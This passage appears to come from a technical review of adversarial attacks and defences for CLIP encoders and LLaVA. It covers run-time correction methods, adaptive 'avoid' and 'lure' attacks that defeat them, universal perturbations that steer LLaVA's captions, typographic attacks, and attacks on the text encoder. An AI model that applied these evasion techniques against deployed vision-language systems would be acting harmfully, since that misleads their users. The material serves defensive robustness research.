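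The same bound applies to each patch embedding that LLaVA uses. But LLaVA's connector was trained on clean-image embeddings with their original lengths, so the developer would probably have to retrain it for the averaged ones. A certified limit on how far the embeddings can move would still not certify the answer, because even a small change in the embeddings could in principle alter what the language model writes.

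## Can an attacked embedding be corrected at run time?

The defences in this section use CLIP itself to test each image and then correct the ones that look attacked. They need little or no training. In tests at 4/255, they raise accuracy from almost zero to between about 20% and 80%, depending on the method. But nearly all of these tests used attacks that were not designed to defeat the correction, and most of the gain disappears when the attacker plans for it.

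### How attacked embeddings respond to noise

All these methods rely on attacked embeddings responding to small changes of the image differently from clean ones. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, measure this response by adding random noise $n$ to the image and calculating the relative drift of the embedding:

$$\tau(x) = \frac{\|g(x+n)-g(x)\|_2}{\|g(x)\|_2}$$

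Drift is the distance an embedding moves divided by its original length, so an embedding of length 10 that moves by 3 has a drift of 0.3. Under weak random noise, up to about 4/255 per pixel value, attacked images drift less than clean ones. Xing and colleagues call this false stability. They argue that the attack has already moved the image in the direction that raises the loss most, and that random noise has hardly any component in that direction. This does not explain why the embedding would also respond less in all the other directions, so false stability is better treated as an observation than as a derived result.

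Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, found that the order reverses as the noise grows. The embeddings of attacked images start to move much further than those of clean ones, and the two groups become easier to tell apart. The same reversal occurs with Gaussian noise and with strong changes of colour or geometry. The difference also appears under attacks that use only the image encoder and no class names. They explain this in the same way as the effect of noise on LLaVA, saying that the attacked embedding sits in a narrow region and that weak noise is not enough to move it out.

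The difference between clean and attacked images largely disappears in FARE and a ΔCLIP encoder, which are both adversarially trained. The difference therefore depends on ordinary CLIP's vulnerability to attack, and a developer who has switched to a robust encoder cannot use it to decide which images to correct.

### Test-time counterattack

Xing and colleagues' method, test-time counterattack (TTC), corrects the image by attacking it again. It first adds random noise of up to 4/255 and measures the drift. If the drift is at least 0.2, TTC treats the image as clean and classifies the noisy version. If the drift is lower, TTC uses PGD to search for a perturbation that moves the embedding as far as possible from its current position:

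$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 4/255}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2$$

This is an ordinary encoder-level attack run by the defender. TTC normally takes two steps, then averages the starting noise and the perturbations after each step, with weights of 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%. It adds this average to the image and classifies the result.

The counterattack moves the embedding away from the attacker's chosen position, but *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) points out that nothing in the objective favours moving towards the correct one. The counterattack often works anyway, presumably because the image still contains most of its original content.

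Xing and colleagues tested TTC on 16 image collections with ten-step PGD. Against attacks of size 1/255, it raised CLIP's average accuracy from 2.7% to 39.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 61.5% to 59.8%. At 4/255 they used five counterattack steps, which raised accuracy under attack from 0.1% to 20.6% but lowered clean accuracy more. On ImageNet, it fell from 59.7% to 34.0%. Random noise of the same size gave only 0.06% accuracy under attack at 4/255, so the improvement comes from the gradient steps.

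Unnecessary correction causes much of the accuracy loss on clean images. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik and colleagues replaced TTC's weak-noise test with one that uses noise of 24/255 and corrects only images with a high drift. On eight collections, with a larger encoder (ViT-L/14), the new test raised TTC's clean accuracy from 61.7% to 73.2% and left accuracy under attack at about 70%. When TTC counterattacked every image without a test, clean accuracy was 21.3%.

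### Prompt tuning with R-TPT

R-TPT, which Sheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the text that CLIP compares with the attacked embedding and leaves the embedding itself unchanged. It makes many altered copies of the image (64 in Su and Balogh's tests) and selects those that CLIP classifies with high confidence. It then adjusts the text prompt around the class names to make the predictions more certain. Finally, it averages the predictions for the copies, giving more weight to copies whose embeddings have close neighbours, because an isolated embedding is more likely to be misleading.

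R-TPT's prompt tuning seems to add almost nothing to its robustness. When Malik and colleagues tested the parts separately at 4/255, a plain average over the altered copies gave 55.1% accuracy under attack, and the weighted average gave 61.6%. Adding prompt tuning raised this only to 61.9%. The method therefore works mainly as a vote among the copies, and the vote will be wrong if the attack survives in most of them.

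### ATAC and the direction of the attack

ATAC corrects the embedding directly. It flips the image and rotates it by 15 and 30 degrees each way, which gives five extra views, and embeds each one. On a clean image, these changes move the embedding in various directions. On an attacked image, they all partly undo the attack, so the movements point roughly the same way. ATAC measures their agreement as the average cosine between each movement and the mean movement $\bar d$. If the agreement exceeds 0.85, ATAC corrects the embedding:

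$$g^*(x) = g(x) + 7\,\bar d$$

Suppose the attacked embedding is (0.6, 0.8) and the average over the views is (0.8, 0.6). The mean movement is (0.2, −0.2), and the corrected embedding is (2.0, −0.6), which ATAC then scales to length 1. The views had turned the embedding by 16 degrees, and the correction turns it by 70. (Su and Balogh's own formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would push the embedding further from the views. This is probably a slip, since they argue that the views weaken the attack.)

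ATAC raised CLIP's accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack at 4/255 from 0.1% to 80.9% across 13 datasets. Accuracy on clean images fell from 62.6% to 60.2%, so CLIP with ATAC classifies attacked images much better than clean ones. When the task is to identify aircraft models, CLIP without ATAC classifies 20.1% of clean photographs correctly, while CLIP with ATAC classifies 50.0% of attacked ones correctly.

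Su and Balogh attribute this odd result to information about the correct label in the attack. PGD uses that label to push the embedding away from the correct class, so ATAC can recover the label by reversing the direction of the push, even for an image that CLIP would normally get wrong. When they raised the budget to 127.5/255, which allows a larger perturbation, average accuracy on six collections rose from 81.4% to 88.7%.

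Attacks that depend less on the correct label are harder to undo. On the same six collections, accuracy after correction was 54.1% when the attack stopped as soon as CLIP made a mistake, 35.4% when it aimed at a chosen wrong class, and 37.5% when it moved the embedding as far as possible. The last of these is an encoder-level attack, under which undefended CLIP's accuracy was 10.0%. An attacker would use the same kind of attack against unknown downstream systems, so 37.5% is a better guide than 80.9% to how well correction would protect them.

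CLIPure, another method from 2025, also works on the embedding. According to Su and Balogh, it treats the attack as noise and removes it, guided by either a diffusion model of likely embeddings or cosine similarity.

### Matching the correction to the attack

A defender does not know in advance how strong an attack will be. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, study methods that embed several noisy copies of an image, average the results, and move the original embedding towards this average or beyond it. They show that a little noise works best against weak attacks and more noise against strong ones. But more noise also lowers accuracy on clean images, so no single setting suits every case.

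ReACT-CLIP, which they published in August 2026, sets the noise separately for each image. It measures the drift $d_{\text{low}}$ under weak noise and $d_{\text{high}}$ under stronger noise, and calculates the relative increase:

$$r = \frac{d_{\text{high}}-d_{\text{low}}}{d_{\text{low}}}, \qquad \sigma = 0.03 + 0.042\,r$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise used for the correction. If the drift rises from 0.2 to 0.5, then $r$ is 1.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.093. ReACT-CLIP adds this much noise to ten copies of the image, averages their embeddings, and moves the original embedding towards that average by twice the distance between them. Malik and colleagues chose the constants using images from a single collection, Caltech256, attacked at four budgets.

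ReACT-CLIP uses a separate test to decide whether to correct the image. It makes a slightly altered copy and measures how much CLIP's class probabilities change. It adds this number to $r$ and corrects the image only if the sum is at least 0.7. Of the clean images that CLIP classifies correctly, this test leaves 95.4% unchanged, compared with 74.2% when using $r$ alone.

The table shows their comparison on CLIP ViT-B/32 under ten-step PGD, measured by average accuracy (%) over 12 collections. MAC is a later counterattack method, and SS-TPT is a later prompt-tuning method. AOM moves every embedding using noise of a fixed strength. Defend-CLIP does this only for images with a large relative increase in drift.

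| Defence | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TTC | 62.6 | 32.4 | 23.3 | 9.7 | 5.5 |
| MAC | 66.1 | 23.7 | 33.3 | 19.0 | 8.8 |
| SS-TPT | 63.3 | 55.2 | 36.7 | 24.2 | 13.1 |
| AOM | 50.6 | 55.9 | 49.6 | 30.8 | 13.3 |
| Defend-CLIP | 62.7 | 47.4 | 46.9 | 28.1 | 10.6 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 59.9 | 59.8 |

The older methods lose most of their accuracy as the attack budget grows, though MAC peaks at 4/255. ReACT-CLIP stays near 60% throughout. Malik and colleagues credit the adjustable noise with almost 50 points of the difference at 16/255. However, the fixed version in that comparison has exactly Defend-CLIP's scores. Defend-CLIP moves the embedding only 1.2 times as far as the average, while ReACT-CLIP moves it twice as far. The comparison therefore changes both the noise and the distance, so the noise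 may account for less of the gain than they claim.

ATAC shows that a defence can withstand large attack budgets without separately estimating the attack's strength. It always multiplies the embedding's movement by 7, but it measures that movement anew for each image. The methods that fail are those whose corrections do not grow with the attack's strength.

### A planted detector

*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) makes attacked images easier to detect by editing the encoder. A backdoor is normally a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a network so that a certain trigger produces a certain output. In this defence, the defender plants one that reacts to attacks.

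The defender collects 1,000 ImageNet photographs together with attacked versions and measures how the attack changes the class token's activations in one middle layer. From the average change, the method derives a trigger direction $t$ along which clean images vary little. It also chooses an output direction $y$ that clean images hardly use, based on an arbitrary phrase such as "a white teapot". It then changes the layer's weight matrix:

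$$W' = W + \frac{y\,t^\top}{\|t\|_2^2}$$

Wang and colleagues set the length of $t$ to 5 and that of $y$ to 40, so the edit turns a shift of 1 that an attack causes along the trigger direction into a shift of 40/5 = 8 in the output along $y$. The detector flags an image when the output along $y$ reaches 1.93, so a shift of about 0.24 along the trigger direction is enough if the output was near zero before. The defence then takes two steps away from the current embedding, much like TTC, and a third step towards the activations typical of clean images.

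Wang and colleagues report that average accuracy under attack across 16 datasets rises from 1.0% to 52.3%, with clean accuracy preserved. They use a ViT-B/16 encoder and a default attack budget of only 1/255. They calibrate the detector on this kind of attack, ten-step PGD at 1/255, but report that it also works against others.

### Attacks made before the defence is switched on

For many of these results, researchers attacked ordinary CLIP, saved the altered images, and only then switched on the defence. *Beyond False Stability* states that its attacks target the base CLIP model and that it assumes attackers who are "unaware of the deployed defense". ReACT-CLIP makes the same assumption. Xing and colleagues likewise give the attacker CLIP's weights but no knowledge of TTC.

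This procedure measures how well a defence corrects attacks that were not designed to survive correction. The attacker raises undefended CLIP's loss for a fixed number of steps and never checks whether the answer is still wrong after the correction. A correction that works on these images may fail on other perturbed images within the same budget.

The assumption is realistic for an attacker who alters a picture once, using public CLIP, and posts it where many unknown products may process it. It may also hold for a company that keeps its defence private, if attackers cannot repeatedly test images against the product. It is unrealistic once a defence becomes common, because attackers can then run it themselves. The code for TTC and ReACT-CLIP is public.

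Malik and colleagues also defend the assumption in *Beyond False Stability* by arguing that they use strong noise only to detect attacks and apply the correction to the original image. This does not protect the detector, because an attacker can also calculate the drift and look for a misclassified image with low drift.

The assumption also makes comparisons with retrained encoders unfair, as it did for DiffCAP. In Xing and colleagues' tests at 1/255, CLIP with TTC scored 39.2% and a FARE encoder scored 20.0%, but only FARE faced an attacker with access to the whole defence.

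### When the attacker plans for the correction

Researchers had already met this problem with ordinary image classifiers. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), Croce, Gowal and colleagues designed attacks for individual defences that adjust the image or the network at run time. None of the defences was much more robust than the fixed model underneath, and some weakened it while adding computation. Xing and colleagues cite the study and list adaptive attacks among TTC's limitations. The risk is greater for ordinary CLIP, which has almost no robustness if the correction fails.

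An attacker can include TTC in the search by treating the counterattack as part of the network. Xing and colleagues describe such an attack, which replaces the several counterattack steps with one to make the gradient easier to compute. They don't report accuracy under this attack.

Su and Balogh ran such attacks on both ATAC and TTC. The on-off decision in each defence blocks the gradient, so they replaced it with a steep but smooth curve. They tried two strategies against ATAC. The "avoid" attack makes the views disagree, so that ATAC leaves the attacked embedding uncorrected. The "lure" attack produces an image whose views agree, so that ATAC corrects the embedding, but whose corrected embedding is wrong. They built a similar pair for TTC, one of which was the attack Xing and colleagues had proposed.

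| Defence | Standard PGD | Avoid | Lure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16.5 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| ATAC | 76.7 | 24.3 | 7.2 |

The table gives the paper's average accuracies in per cent over six collections at 4/255. Averaging the separate collections' scores gives slightly different figures, such as 79.7% and 7.7% for ATAC under standard PGD and "lure", but the conclusion is the same. ATAC loses 52 points under one attack and 69 under the other, while TTC loses about 14 and 15. Part of TTC's loss may come from a smaller counterattack budget, which is listed as 2/255 instead of 4/255 for its adaptive test.

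ATAC's remaining 7.2% robustness, which Su and Balogh stress is "nontrivial", would probably fall further under a longer search, because each attack used only ten steps. They also stress that ATAC takes longer to attack, but the extra time is a weak defence. An attack took 0.65 seconds per image, compared with about 0.15 for TTC, and even a search a hundred times as long would take little more than a minute.

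"Lure" also worked better than "avoid" on every collection. On Caltech256, ATAC kept 47.5% accuracy under "avoid" but only 15.8% under "lure". Pushing the embedding away from the correct class tends to make the views agree, so an attacker who wants them to disagree has to push it less far. It is easier to let the correction happen and steer it to a wrong answer. A better detector would therefore not solve the problem, because an attacker can exploit the correction itself.

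*Beyond False Stability* includes one test that resembles an adaptive attack. When the attacker used expectation over transformation, the average of clean and attacked accuracy fell by only 1.0 to 2.6 points across three defences. But the paper's general procedure is to compute attacks on base CLIP, and it does not describe an attack through the detector and the correction. The small drop is therefore weak evidence of how the defences would perform against an attacker who knows about them.

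One of ReACT-CLIP's own results suggests that the attacks were too weak to test the defence properly. Under 100-step PGD on nine collections, accuracy rose from 59.0% at a budget of 1/255 to 64.3% at 16/255. Every image allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so the best attack at the larger budget must do at least as much damage. The larger perturbation fools undefended CLIP more thoroughly, but it also makes the image easier to detect and correct. An informed attacker would look for a perturbation that fools CLIP while keeping $r$ low, so that ReACT-CLIP applies too small a correction or none.

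ReACT-CLIP scored 59.0% under the stronger AutoAttack at 16/255, but those images were also generated against undefended CLIP, so the result does not show whether the defence withstands an attack aimed at it. A useful test would run a long attack through the two noise measurements, the class probabilities and the final correction, averaging over the random noise.

### Can these corrections protect LLaVA?

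Nearly all these tests use zero-shot classification, and some of the methods depend on it. R-TPT needs a list of class names, and its output is a class. ReACT-CLIP uses class probabilities to decide whether to correct an image. A developer could use its drift measurement alone, but in the tests on 12 collections this lowered clean accuracy from 65.4% to 62.5% and accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 58.5% to 53.8%.

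ATAC needs no class names until the final comparison, but it corrects only the vector for the whole image. LLaVA-1.5 uses 576 patch embeddings instead. When ATAC rotates the image, each patch covers a different part of the scene, so the developer would have to match up the patches before comparing them. ATAC also scales the corrected vector to length 1, while LLaVA's connector takes embeddings of the original length. The noisy averages in ReACT-CLIP do not have the matching problem because noise does not move anything in the image.

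TTC and Backdoor as Probe are easier to transfer because their output is a corrected image, which any downstream system can process. But both measure success on the vector for the whole image or on the class token, and the patch embeddings may remain wrong. A counterattack that recovers the label "dog" may also distort the lettering on a sign, and this damage would not show up in a classification score.

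Of these methods, only Backdoor as Probe has a reported result on vision-language models. Wang and colleagues say it generalises to attacks on large vision-language models, and their tests include CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5. But the attacker's knowledge of the defence matters as much here as in classification. To judge the method, a developer would need captioning and question-answering scores under a task-level attack that passes through both the edited encoder and the correction, at the perturbation sizes used in other tests of LLaVA (4/255 and 8/255).

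### Added running time

Su and Balogh timed three of the defences on 1,000 images with one RTX A6000 graphics processor. Undefended CLIP took 3.6 seconds, ATAC 18.4, TTC 20.7 and R-TPT 916. ATAC and TTC take five to six times as long as CLIP alone, and R-TPT takes about 250 times as long, or nearly a second per image.

Detecting attacks first can save much of this time. The strong-noise test in *Beyond False Stability* needs one extra pass through the encoder and lets 90.3% of clean images skip the full correction. ReACT-CLIP needs about four passes for an image it leaves alone and ten more for one it corrects. Wang and colleagues say Backdoor as Probe is up to 5.7 times as fast as comparable methods. In a system like LLaVA, a few extra encoder passes would add proportionally less time, because the language model does most of the computation.

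## Which attacks through the encoder fall outside what the defences were built for?

Researchers built most defences for shared encoders against attacks that can change every pixel of a single image by a few intensity levels. Attackers can also concentrate the change on a few pixels, cover part of the picture with a visible patch, or reuse one perturbation on every image. They can also write a misleading word on an object, or alter the text that CLIP compares with the image. Adversarially trained encoders resist reused perturbations well, but the evidence on patches is poor. Misleading words on objects and altered text probably need separate defences.

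### One perturbation for every picture

A universal perturbation is a fixed pattern that the attacker computes once and then adds to any picture. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, compute such a pattern $\delta$ on many public encoders at once, in the hope that it will also fool encoders they do not have:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 12/255}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\big(g_i(x+\delta),\, g_i(x)\big)\right]$$

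Here $x$ ranges over ImageNet photographs and $g_1$ to $g_k$ are the encoders in use at the current step. X-Transfer draws these from a pool of up to 64, because computing gradients through the whole pool at every step would take too long. It picks the encoders with the highest values of

$$R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

where $R_i$ is a running average of the similarity that the pattern leaves on encoder $i$, $n_i$ is the number of times the attack has used that encoder, and $n$ is the total number of selections. A high $R_i$ means that the pattern does not yet fool the encoder. Suppose that, after 1,000 selections, one encoder has an average of 0.8 from 100 uses and another has 0.3 from 10 uses. Their scores are 1.17 and 1.48, so the attack returns to the second encoder, which it has rarely tried.

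With a pool of 16 encoders, using four per step took 2.3 processor-days, compared with 8 processor-days for using all 16. The selection rule above adds little to the average success rate, which was 69.2% with the rule and 66.9% with random selection.

Huang and colleagues tested the patterns on nine CLIP encoders outside the pool, including five of OpenAI's. They measured success as the share of its clean score that a system lost. With a pool of 64, one pattern removed 75.6% of the encoders' accuracy on average across eight classification datasets, compared with 51.6% for the best earlier universal attack.

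The same pattern did less damage to vision-language models. It cut LLaVA's captioning score on COCO by 29.6%, MiniGPT-4's by 28.6%, OpenFlamingo's by 53.3% and BLIP-2's by 64.1%. MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 use the same image encoder, so the difference between them must come from the connector, the language model or the input resolution. A larger pool did not always strengthen the attack. On VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people, all four models lost slightly less with a pool of 64 than with one of 32.

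The universal pattern does less damage than a perturbation computed for each image on LLaVA's own encoder. However, it does not require that encoder or any computation per image, so it is suitable for altering images in bulk.

In a targeted version, the pattern moves every image's embedding towards a sentence of the attacker's choice. One such sentence described a great white shark flying over a bridge. When this pattern was added to a night view of a city, LLaVA's output was "A shark is flying over a city."

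### How robust encoders fare against other kinds of perturbation

Huang and colleagues also tried their patterns on FARE² and TeCoA², the encoders trained at 2/255. Although the patterns' budget was six times as large, they removed only 13.4% of FARE²'s accuracy and 6.6% of TeCoA²'s. Adversarial training therefore gives good protection against an attacker who prepares one pattern on ordinary encoders. But the pool contained no adversarially trained encoder, so the result does not cover an attacker who prepares for adversarially trained encoders.

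An attacker's options depend on how the perturbation is measured. An ℓ2 budget, as in randomised smoothing, limits only the length of the whole perturbation. If that budget equals the length of a uniform change of 4/255, an attacker could change every value in a square of 20 × 20 pixels by about 45/255 and leave the rest of the image unchanged. An encoder trained at 4/255 has not been trained on a change that large in any pixel. A patch attack goes further and replaces part of the image with any colours the attacker chooses.

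The table shows the percentage of zero-shot accuracy that each kind of universal perturbation removed. The figures for ordinary encoders are for the pool of 64.

| Perturbation | Nine ordinary CLIP encoders | FARE² | TeCoA² |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 12/255 per pixel value | 75.6 | 13.4 | 6.6 |
| ℓ2, length penalised | 89.7 | 58.3 | 27.0 |
| Patch, area penalised | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.8 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the robust encoders remain vulnerable to ℓ2 perturbations and patches, probably because their training covered only the usual kind of perturbation budget. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because the experiment penalised the size of these perturbations but did not cap it.

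For patches, the attack learns a mask that gives each pixel a weight between 0 (the original image) and 1 (the patch), and adds the sum of these weights, times a constant, to its loss. With the pool of 64, the constant is 0.00001, so covering all 50,176 pixels adds only about 0.5 to the loss, while lowering the average cosine similarity from 1 to 0.4 subtracts 0.6. Another penalty favours smooth patterns but does not limit their area. The attack can therefore lower its total loss by covering the entire picture, which leaves none of the original image for any encoder to recognise.

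The constant also confounds the comparison between pools. The success rate of patches on ordinary encoders rose from 49.9% with a pool of 16 encoders to 96.0% with a pool of 64, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the additional encoders. But the penalty on patch size was three times as heavy for the smaller pool, so the larger pool's patches may have succeeded more often because they were bigger. A fairer test would fix the patch at, say, 5% of the image and compute it on the robust encoder itself.

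The ℓ2 results have a similar problem, because some of these perturbations may be larger than the ones in the first row as well as differently distributed. A change of 12/255 to every pixel value has an ℓ2 norm of 18.3, and the lightest penalty on it would be only 0.27. TeCoA²'s lead over FARE² is consistent with this, since TeCoA² also did better in the 2024 tests when the attack exceeded the training budget. All these tests of robust encoders used classification, so they do not show how LLaVA with FARE would respond.

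### Written words in the picture

Many of X-Transfer's patterns contain shapes that look like nonsense text, and the vision-language models often described the altered pictures as book or album covers. An attacker can exploit CLIP's sensitivity to text much more simply, by writing a word on the object or pasting it into the image. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) give the example of a photographed cat that CLIP classifies as a goose because the word "Goose" appears across it. This typographic attack requires no gradients or access to the encoder.

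Resistance to small pixel changes may not protect an encoder against misleading text in an image. Black letters on a white background change some pixels by the full 255 steps, far more than any change the defences were trained on. FARE also trains the new encoder to copy the original's mistakes, so if the original embeds a cat with a "Goose" label as a goose, the new one should too. However, LLaVA reads text less accurately with FARE, which might weaken attacks that use small lettering. Schlarmann and colleagues tested FARE and TeCoA with pixel perturbations, so their results do not establish whether either defence resists attacks that use text.

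The defences against written words locate the parts of the encoder that process text. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the class token after each layer of several CLIP encoders, some to predict the object in the picture and others to predict the word pasted over it. Information about the object built up gradually, but information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the classifiers identified the word with more than 99% accuracy.

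The word reaches the class token through attention heads, the units of a transformer that copy information from one position to another. Hufe and colleagues pasted text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the image patches fell on the text. If a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the patches, including 0.6 to those containing text, its score for that image is 0.75. A few heads scored far above the rest.

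Dyslexify then switches heads off one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. It keeps a head off only if this improves accuracy on images with misleading words, and it stops when accuracy on ordinary images has fallen by 1 point. The method needs no retraining and removes at most 10.1% of the heads. It raised accuracy by up to 22 points on ImageNet photographs with misleading words and by up to 31 points on other collections. Accuracy on ordinary images mostly stayed within a point of the original, and the largest loss was 1.7 points, on aircraft models.

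*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a method that suppresses individual features, which an auxiliary network extracts from the encoder's last layer. This raised accuracy on a set of photographs with handwritten labels from 54% to 79%. Defense-Prefix, an older method that adds a learned token to the text prompt, reached 83%, and the two together reached 88%.

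Liu and colleagues locate the heads without class labels. They train a small network to break each head's output into separate features, then check whether the images that activate each feature resemble one another. Images of Siamese cats resemble one another, but images that share only the lettering on a sign don't, so a head with many features activated by dissimilar images probably processes text. The defence shifts such a head's attention from the patches to the class token. It improved results under attack by up to 46.9% and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1%.

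A later variant acts only when a head responds unusually strongly. Let $\varphi_i(x)$ be the length of what head $i$ adds to the class token, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ its mean and standard deviation on images without text. The method suppresses the head if

$$\frac{\varphi_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i} > \theta$$

With a mean of 2.0, a standard deviation of 0.3 and a threshold of 3 standard deviations, the defence would intervene only when the response exceeds 2.9. This leaves most ordinary images untouched, but, as with the detectors in the run-time defences, it gives an informed attacker a known limit to stay under. Someone with the encoder's weights could add a small pixel perturbation that keeps the response at 2.8 while the word still changes the answer. Liu and colleagues describe their method as a static defence tested against a static family of attacks.

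These methods suit classification better than vision-language models. Dyslexify changes only what the selected heads add to the class token, while LLaVA uses the patch embeddings, which change only indirectly. The written word would therefore probably still reach the language model. Removing it from the patches too would stop the model from reading things like menus and road signs, which many users want it to do. For this reason, Hufe and colleagues recommend their encoders where manipulation by text is a greater danger than losing the ability to read it. If a sign in the picture contains an instruction, even a perfectly accurate encoder will pass it on, and the language model's own training determines whether the model follows it.

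### Attacks on the text encoder

CLIP's text encoder is also a shared component. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion use it to process the user's prompt, and search systems use it to compare a query with stored pictures. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo do not use it, so hardening it does not protect them.

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, adapted FARE to text in a method called LEAF. The attacker may insert, delete or replace up to $k$ characters, and training keeps the embedding of the altered sentence $S'$ close to the original encoder's embedding of the intact one:

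$$\min_{T'}\;\sum_{S}\;\max_{S'}\;\|T'(S') - T(S)\|_2^2$$

Here $T$ is the original text encoder and $T'$ the one under training. PGD cannot take small steps between letters, so LEAF tries a space at each of 50 random positions in the sentence and keeps the position that increases the loss most. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that increases the loss most. The search took 3.2 seconds for 128 sentences, compared with 15.2 for the fastest version of an earlier attack, and gave almost the same robustness after training.

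The attack used in training is not allowed to create new English words. Without this rule, it can turn "bear" into "beer", and training then pulls together the embeddings of two things that the encoder should keep apart. With a FARE image encoder, training without the rule lowered clean zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 74.7% to 65.5%, while training with it lowered accuracy only to 72.6%.

The table shows the accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14, in per cent, for every combination of encoders. In the news task, the model sorts short texts into four subjects by comparing each text with one picture per subject.

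| Image encoder | Text encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | News, clean | News, one character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 76.4 | 0.0 | 74.4 | 44.7 |
| FARE | Original | 74.7 | 47.6 | 78.7 | 44.5 |
| Original | LEAF | 73.4 | 0.0 | 73.9 | 60.1 |
| FARE | LEAF | 72.6 | 46.0 | 78.0 | 63.2 |

Each robust encoder protects only its own input. Using the image and text encoders together protects both, but lowers accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs by about 4 points. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested only attacks that altered either the image or the text, and they point out that an attacker who optimises both together might still succeed. They also left out attacks that replace whole words, because these often change the sentence's meaning.

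In retrieval, the attacker altered a query to move its embedding towards that of an unrelated sentence. When two characters were altered, the share of queries for which ordinary CLIP returned the right COCO picture first fell from 49.1% to 30.7%. For the robust pair of encoders, it fell from 48.7% to 40.2%. Both encoders in that pair differed from ordinary CLIP's, so the comparison does not isolate LEAF's contribution.

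The image generation tests do isolate the text encoder's effect, because nothing else differs. Abad Rocamora and colleagues put LEAF encoders into Stable Diffusion XL without retraining the rest and scored how well each picture matched the unaltered caption. On clean prompts, the original encoders scored 31.9 and the LEAF encoders 31.8. LEAF reduced the drop under attack but did not prevent it. With two characters altered, the original encoders scored 24.6 and the LEAF encoders 27.1, and with four, 19.1 and 22.4.

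### Does publishing a robust encoder help attackers?

Mei and colleagues' VEAttack experiments showed that perturbations made on FARE or TeCoA can do more harm to vision-language models with other encoders than perturbations made on ordinary CLIP. But ordinary CLIP is the better source if the target uses ordinary CLIP, as it was for LLaVA in the same experiments. X-Transfer also reached its high success rates without any robust encoder in its pool. Its selection rule favours encoders that are hard to fool, so it would be easy to test adding FARE or TeCoA, which might produce patterns that work on both robust and ordinary systems. This could fail if a pattern strong enough to move a robust encoder exceeds the perturbation budget.

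Transfer probably depends heavily on the attack budget. Mei and colleagues tested other encoders with changes of up to 16/255, four times the budget used to train the robust encoders. At 4/255, an attack hardly moves FARE's embedding, so the attacker has little signal to transfer. Transfer can also fail between ordinary encoders. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) reports that ALIGN, an image and text model with a quite different architecture from CLIP's, keeps some of its accuracy on images attacked through CLIP.

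A robust text encoder can also help an attacker by making it easier to recover a text from its embedding. Abad Rocamora and colleagues searched for sentences whose embeddings matched those of 100 hidden captions. They recovered 34.4% of the words with ordinary CLIP and 46.4% with LEAF, though mostly in the wrong order. They present this as a gain in interpretability, but it would be a drawback for a company that relies on stored embeddings to conceal private text.

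Withholding a robust encoder would not deny attackers much. Fine-tuning CLIP with FARE takes little compute, and the images and the method are public, so a determined attacker could make a substitute. Secrecy would hinder attackers more for encoders that need adversarial training on billions of images, but developers who cannot afford such training most need those encoders to be public.
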